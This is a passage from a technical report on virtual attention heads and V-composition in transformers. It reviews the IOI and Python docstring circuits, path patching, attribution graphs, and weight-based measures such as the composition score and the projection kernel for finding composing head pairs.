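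For example, suppose a name mover splits its attention between one "Mary" and one "John", and adds 5 times each name's attention weight to that name's logit. Without a signal from the virtual head, both names have the same attention score, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the name mover contributes nothing to the logit difference. The signal lowers the score for "John" by 2, which changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12 and raises the contribution to 3.8.

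| What one does to the virtual head | Attention to "Mary" | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it in place | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| Remove it and recompute the pattern | 0.50 | 0 |
| Remove it with the pattern frozen | 0.88 | 3.8 |

Term-importance analysis would attribute the whole 3.8 to the order-one path from "Mary" through the name mover. It would count only what the virtual head adds to the output by other routes, such as any direct effect of the S-inhibition head's output on the logits. The model can therefore depend on a virtual head even when its frozen-pattern effect is small.

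This also complicates the result from Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, although less than one might expect. A virtual head in a two-layer model ends in the last layer, so there is no later head whose attention it could change, and the ablation counts everything it does. The ablation misses effects on later attention only in models with at least three layers. Part of the difference between shallow and deep models could therefore be work that the ablation can't measure.

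An ablation that covers both kinds of effect would cut the V-links and let later attention patterns recompute. Path patching does this for one link at a time. Cutting all the V-links at once in a deep model would create the unfamiliar inputs described earlier, and it would be hard to tell lost information from general disruption.

### Looking two tokens back in Python code

A smaller model contains a virtual head very similar to the "two tokens back" example from the start of this report. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how this model predicts argument names in a docstring, the description that follows a Python function's definition. If the definition lists "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has just described "size", the next name should be "files".

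The researchers traced the information about "size" by replacing parts of the model's activations with ones from altered prompts:

- In layer 1, head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) copies it from "size" to the comma that follows.
- In layer 2, head 2.0 copies it from the comma to "files".
- In layer 3, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend from the end of the prompt to "files", because that position now carries a record of "size", and copy "files" to the output.

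The circuit uses V-composition, since head 2.0 moves what head 1.4 wrote. Both heads attend to roughly the last few tokens, and together they carry information across two tokens. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that virtual heads might do this. The model has no MLPs, so the pair would be an exact virtual head if not for layer normalization.

As in the IOI circuit, the virtual head acts by changing where later heads attend, but here it supplies their keys instead of their queries. The queries come from head 1.4 again. At the end of the prompt, this head acts as an induction head and fetches "size" from the previous docstring line. A frozen-pattern ablation would not detect this virtual head's contribution either.

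The evidence for this chain is weaker than for the IOI chain. Heimersheim and Janiak inferred the type of each link from where information appeared and where the heads attended, but did not test the links separately. When they kept eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others, the model chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later rebuilt the proposed circuit as 37 individual connections and tested it. They measured the logit of the right name minus that of the highest-scoring wrong name. This difference averaged 0.48 for the full model, −0.62 for the eight heads with all their connections, and −1.6 for the 37 connections alone, so the proposed connections are not enough to do the task on their own.

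Conmy and colleagues also ran an automatic search that tests connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. One search kept 34 connections, closely matched the proposed circuit, and performed about as badly. Another kept 98 connections and reached 0.32. The search independently found heads 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, which supports the outline of the circuit. However, much of the model's performance depends on connections outside it.

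The same paper describes a chain in GPT-2 small that delivers content more directly to the output. For example, after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the model should continue with "he". Two heads carry information from the name to "is", and two later heads carry it from "is" to the end, where they produce the pronoun. The later heads read this information through their values, but after an MLP at "is" has processed it. The chain resembles a virtual head but doesn't count as one, because no product of OV matrices describes what the MLP does. Such chains could be common in models with MLPs, and a count of path terms leaves them out.

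### A small model that depends on V-composition

Adhikari trained tiny attention-only models on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input contains two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must output the other name. With six possible names, there are only 60 inputs, and the models trained on all of them.

A two-layer model with one head per layer solved the task. Adhikari then subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% when he removed it from the queries, 93% from the values and 27% from the keys. The paper's abstract says that the model composes "primarily through query-key interactions", but the ablations suggest that it composes mainly through queries and values, as the main text acknowledges.

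The value ablation is especially informative because it leaves the second head's attention pattern unchanged and removes only the content that passes through both heads. Since the model has no MLPs or layer normalization, this deletes the order-two term from the full model and keeps everything else. This is the removal test proposed in the previous section, and it shows that the virtual head is essential here. Elhage and colleagues' finding that order-two terms have little effect therefore does not hold for all two-layer models.

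Without information about which name was repeated, a model could still pick one of the two names at random and be right half the time. A 93% drop leaves only four correct answers out of 60, so the ablation gives the second head wrong information instead of just removing information it needs. The three drops also add up to far more than 100%, so they can't be read as shares of the work.

The task doesn't require composition either. A one-layer model with two heads also solved it perfectly. One head raised the logits of both names, and the other raised the right name and lowered the wrong one. Adhikari suggests that composition may be easier to learn than two heads that work in separate subspaces. The two-layer model also had more capacity per head, since each head could use all eight dimensions of the residual stream, while those in the one-layer model had four each. Whether a virtual head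 appears can depend on the model's architecture as well as on the task.

### Adding up paths without listing them

Path patching tests links that a researcher has already singled out. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead used a method that covers all paths between two points at once. They replaced a model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of features, which are units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. They then graphed how the active features influence one another on a given prompt.

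The attention heads stay in place, with frozen attention patterns and frozen normalization divisors. Between two features, information can then travel only through linear maps. Suppose a source feature with activation $a_s$ writes the vector $d_s$ at layer $m$, and a target feature reads along the direction $e_t$ at layer $n$. The strength of the connection is

$$a_s\; e_t^{T} \Big[ \prod_{l=n-1}^{m} \Big( \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h \in H_l} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h \Big) \Big]_{ts}\, d_s ,$$

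where the subscript $ts$ picks out the source and target positions. (A feature in Ameisen and colleagues' substitute can write to several layers, in which case one adds up the results.) The product in brackets is the same as in the path expansion, but nobody has to multiply it out. A backward pass starts with $e_t$ and multiplies it by one layer's map after another. The vector that arrives at each earlier layer and position gives the strength of every connection from there by a simple dot product.

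With 12 heads per layer, there are about 138 billion routes between two features separated by ten layers. One backward pass sums them all exactly, using about as much compute as ordinary backpropagation.

The total doesn't show what each virtual head contributes, though. A connection of strength 2 could come from one head, from a single long chain or from a million tiny terms. If one head contributes 3 and a virtual head contributes −3, they cancel and no connection appears. Comparing single heads with virtual heads therefore requires work beyond Ameisen and colleagues' graphs.

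Freezing the patterns also leaves out why each head attends where it does, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later returns to "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The frozen-pattern graph has a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but doesn't show why the model attended there. A graph of this kind for the IOI task would likewise connect "Mary" to the answer and omit the virtual heads that directed attention to that name.

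Kamath and colleagues addressed both problems. To explain attention, they wrote the residual stream at the query and key positions as sums of features, which splits the attention score into one term for each pair of features, as it split into four parts in the opening section. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle made an important contribution. When the researchers suppressed these features only where the relevant heads compute their keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead.

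"Checkpointing" identifies which heads carry a connection by placing features at every layer and drawing connections only between neighbouring layers. Each connection can then pass through at most one head, and its strength divides cleanly among the heads of that layer. A virtual head becomes two consecutive connections with a feature between them, and that feature describes what the chain carries. But recovering the virtual head's total effect requires adding up the products of connection strengths over all the features in between, and for long chains the number of combinations again becomes very large.

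In principle, this method could recover the kind of virtual head found in the IOI circuit. One would find a feature in the name movers' queries that steers them away from the first "John", then trace that feature back through an S-inhibition head to the second "John", and from there through a duplicate-token head to the first. Kamath and colleagues proposed something similar for multiple-choice questions, in which one step copies the letter "B" to the text of the correct answer and a later head copies it from there to the end. Their experiments changed which option carried the "correct answer" features. The results support their account of where the heads attend more directly than they support the two-step copying.

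The method explains attention scores, but the final weights also depend on the scores of all competing positions, and the researchers still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. Compensation is also a problem. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and needed fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of the rest. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", later heads start doing so instead.

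## Searching the weights for virtual heads

Path patching can test a link between two heads, but someone must first pick the pair. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Patching one pair takes two runs per prompt once the recordings exist, so testing every pair on 100 prompts would take about 1.9 million runs, and the results would apply only to prompts like those.

A cheaper approach is to look for pairs whose weight matrices fit together, which requires no text at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every pair of heads in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, along with more than 600 million pairs involving single MLP neurons. (This is not the Wang of the IOI study.)

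### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the composition score. For V-composition it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the size of the virtual head's OV matrix, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. For K-composition the later head's QK matrix replaces its OV matrix, and for Q-composition the transpose of the QK matrix does.

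Take a residual stream with two dimensions. The earlier head reads from dimension one and writes to dimension one. Later head $a$ reads from dimension one and writes to dimension two, while later head $b$ reads from and writes to dimension two:

$$W^{h_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{a} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ 1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{b} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ 0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

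All three norms are 1. The product $W^{a} W^{h_1}$ equals $W^a$, so this pair scores 1. The product $W^{b} W^{h_1}$ is zero, so this pair scores 0.

Real heads also overlap by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang derived that $C^2$ averages exactly $1/d$ when either head's subspace is rotated at random, where $d$ is the width of the stream. With 768 dimensions, that corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Wang also derived the variance, which gives each pair's distance from chance in standard deviations.

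In seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, Wang found that 70% to 89% of head pairs scored far from chance. Some scored far below it, meaning that the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than a random head would. In GPT-2 small, even 70% of pairs would be about 6,650, so a significance test hardly narrows the search. The score is more useful for ranking pairs than for deciding which ones are real.

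A chain of three heads has to be scored by the norm of the triple product, because its two links can both be strong while nothing passes through the whole chain. The second head may turn the first head's signal into something that the third doesn't read. A model of GPT-2 small's size has 380,160 such chains, which is still a manageable number.

### The bug in the 2021 diagram

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that their two-layer model had significant K-composition with one first-layer head and no significant Q- or V-composition. Chris Olah, a coauthor, later published a correction. To save time, the team had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other before taking the norm. This is valid for computing a trace or eigenvalues, but it can change a Frobenius norm. In the example above, $W^{a} W^{h_1}$ has norm 1, but $W^{h_1} W^{a}$ has norm 0.

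For K-composition, the faulty code measured how much a later head builds its queries from the subspace that the earlier head writes to. Induction heads do this with the previous-token head's output, so the diagram highlighted them and filtered out most other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the strong K-composition but also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two induction heads and another head that spreads its attention over several recent tokens.

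The same error affected the V-composition scores, so the original diagram was poor evidence that V-composition was absent. The loss ablation doesn't use these norms, so the error doesn't affect its result.

### Why the score misses known links

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on pairs of heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Path patching had already shown that these heads interact, but their scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

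The reason becomes clearer when one splits the matrices up. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction, writes one direction and has a strength called its singular value. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. Wang shows that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl},$$

where $q_l$ is the share of the earlier head's total squared strength in its $l$-th output direction, $p_k$ is the share of the later head's in its $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two directions.

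The score therefore depends on how concentrated the heads are as well as on how well they fit. Two heads that put all their strength into one shared direction score 1. Two heads that share all 64 directions, with equal strength in each, score only 0.125. One remedy is to divide by the largest norm the product could have, given the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the two matrices:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \big(\sigma_i^{h_2} \sigma_i^{h_1}\big)^2}$$

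Both pairs then score 1. This change applies equally to Q-, K- and V-composition, but it is justified by a mathematical argument, not by a test against a known circuit.

It also doesn't help with narrow channels. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong directions and share exactly one, while the rest point at random. The shared direction raises the original score only from 0.036 to 0.039. That increase would stand out among truly random matrices, but trained heads vary much more than random ones.

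Merullo and colleagues instead scored each component of a head separately. In the example above, the component with the shared direction scores 0.125 against the later head, and the other 63 score about 0.036. Comparing components of the same head also removes any factor that raises or lowers all of that head's scores.

They tried this on one example of each kind of composition:

- **V-composition.** Two of the 64 components of head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, stood out in their scores with the S-inhibition heads. In sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.
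- **Q-composition.** Each S-inhibition head had a dominant component in its scores with name mover 9.9. In head 8.6, this component was five standard deviations above the average.
- **K-composition.** No component stood out between a previous-token head and an induction head. This is among the best-established links in the field, so the lack of an outlier is weak evidence that a link is missing.

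The components that mattered were not the strongest ones. Merullo and colleagues found that in the normal model, the name mover's attention to "Mary" exceeded its attention to the first "John" by about 0.7. This difference was still about 0.3 when they kept only the best-scoring component of each S-inhibition head, but fell to 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value. The whole-matrix score gives the most weight to the strongest components, which helps explain why it missed these links.

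Most of their causal tests concern Q-composition. Deleting the best-scoring component of a single S-inhibition head usually lowered the attention difference by 7% to 14%, although doing so in head 7.3 had little effect. To test the V-link, they added vectors from the duplicate-token head's two-dimensional channel to the residual stream at one of the first two names, just before the S-inhibition heads. This changed which name the name mover avoided, but adding vectors from two other components of the same head did not.

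The experiment is good evidence that later layers can read the channel, but weaker evidence for the virtual head. This is because the duplicate-token head normally writes its signal at the second "John", and a vector added to the stream can reach components other than the S-inhibition heads' values.

V-composition has a practical advantage in many newer models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys. Merullo and colleagues note that this rotation prevents a clean calculation of Q- and K-composition scores. The rotation doesn't affect the OV matrices, so V-composition scores can still be calculated the same way.

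### Measuring shared dimensions

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore the singular values altogether. For V-composition, they compare the 64-dimensional subspace that the earlier head writes to with the one that the later head's value matrix reads from. They find the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The projection kernel is

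$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

It works as a count of shared dimensions, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. By their formula, random subspaces in GPT-2 small would share about 5.3 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The kernel and the composition score rank all 9,504 pairs similarly for V-composition, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlation is only 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most where one would look for candidates.

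To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with roles from the IOI circuit and checked how well each measure ranked those heads above the rest. The numbers below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.25 because a quarter of the heads are labelled.

| Measure | Q-composition | K-composition | V-composition |
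|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Composition score without the heads' other matrices | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general measures of how alike two matrices are. The projection kernel performed best of the five measures on Q- and K-composition but only fourth best on V-composition, barely above chance. On V-composition, it did better than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.164 against 0.114) but slightly worse in Qwen2-0.5B (0.137 against 0.156).

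However, this test is poorly suited to V-composition. Many of the labelled heads, including the name movers, are in the circuit because of Q-composition, and the test would count a real virtual head with no role in IOI as a mistake. A more informative test would check how highly each measure ranks the pairs that path patching identified, in which a duplicate-token or induction head feeds an S-inhibition head's values.

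Of the kernel's twenty highest-scoring V-composition pairs, only one joined two labelled heads, and many led into head 4.7. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this head attends almost entirely to its own position, so its pattern is close to the identity matrix, and multiplying another head's pattern by it leaves that pattern nearly unchanged. A virtual head that ends in 4.7 can therefore change how information is encoded, but it brings in little from positions the first head didn't already attend to. The OV weights alone aren't enough to distinguish such a pair from one that attends two tokens back.

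### Heads may be the wrong unit

All these methods assume that a head is a meaningful part of the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers divided the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple components that can extend across several heads. They trained the components so that only a few matter on any input, and so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output.

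One head in this model looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But nearly all the other heads in its layer seemed at least weakly involved in the same behaviour. A single query component and a single key component favoured recent tokens in several heads. When the researchers removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component had no noticeable effect.

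The heads seemed to read mostly different information from those recent positions. Their input subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this part of the evidence as weak.

If behaviours are spread out like this, the number of virtual heads overstates the number of separate operations. Suppose five heads in one layer and five in a later layer share the task of attending to the previous token. Attention to the token two back is then spread over 25 virtual heads, each of which may be too small to notice in a search. If the five heads in a layer had identical attention patterns, one could add their OV matrices and score the sum as one larger head. Real patterns are only partly alike, so this would be an approximation.

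The count can also be too low. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have several unrelated roles, so one pair of heads could form several virtual heads. Splitting every head into its 64 singular components would turn 9,504 pairs into about 39 million. These components may not match the roles, since a head can have only 64 and they must be perpendicular. Bushnaq and colleagues' method has neither restriction, but they have not yet studied how the method's components interact across attention layers, where they suspect structures like virtual heads may exist.

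A related possibility is attention superposition, in which a layer has more behaviours than heads and spreads them across its heads. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes it as a research priority for Anthropic's interpretability team.

The objection applies to counting virtual heads and to searching for them one pair at a time. It doesn't affect term-importance analysis, which adds up all the heads in each layer, because the total for paths of a given order is the same however one divides a layer.

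### Checking a high score

Wang stresses that weights show which channels a model could use, not what passes through them on real text. In Merullo and colleagues' search, for example, the component that scored highest against name mover 9.9 belonged to head 8.3, which had no known role in IOI. Deleting that component lowered the name mover's attention difference by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly continue the text, such as "book" after "reading", but adding its signal on web text had inconsistent effects on the name mover. It could be just as hard to find a use for a high-scoring V-link as for this Q-link.

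A virtual head with a large OV matrix can still have no effect. The earlier head may rarely write along the shared direction, or the later head may not attend to the positions where the earlier head writes. The layers in between may also alter the signal. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) corrects for these layers before computing the K-composition score by multiplying the earlier head's OV matrix by a map that represents them. A similar correction should be possible for V-composition.

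The cheapest check is to run the model on ordinary text and measure what the virtual head moves. Elhage and colleagues did this for single heads by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source. The equivalent for a virtual head is

$$\big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big)_{ik} \; \big\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} x_k \big\rVert ,$$

with $x_k$ the input to the earlier head at position $k$, after layer normalization. It shows where the virtual head moves something and how large the moved vector is, and one can compare that with the later head's whole output.

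A large contribution still doesn't prove an effect. Chen and colleagues found that interaction scores computed from real runs predicted the damage from removing a component's signal, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers in models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But for attention, the scores measured only a signal's effect on later heads' keys, while the tests removed the signal from those heads' queries, keys and values together. The correlations therefore don't show how well the size of a V-link predicts its effect.

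The last step is therefore to cut the V-link on the texts where the virtual head moves the most and measure the change in loss. One should also cut links with ordinary scores between other heads in the same two layers. If cutting the high-scoring links does no more damage than cutting the ordinary ones, the score is not finding virtual heads that the model needs.
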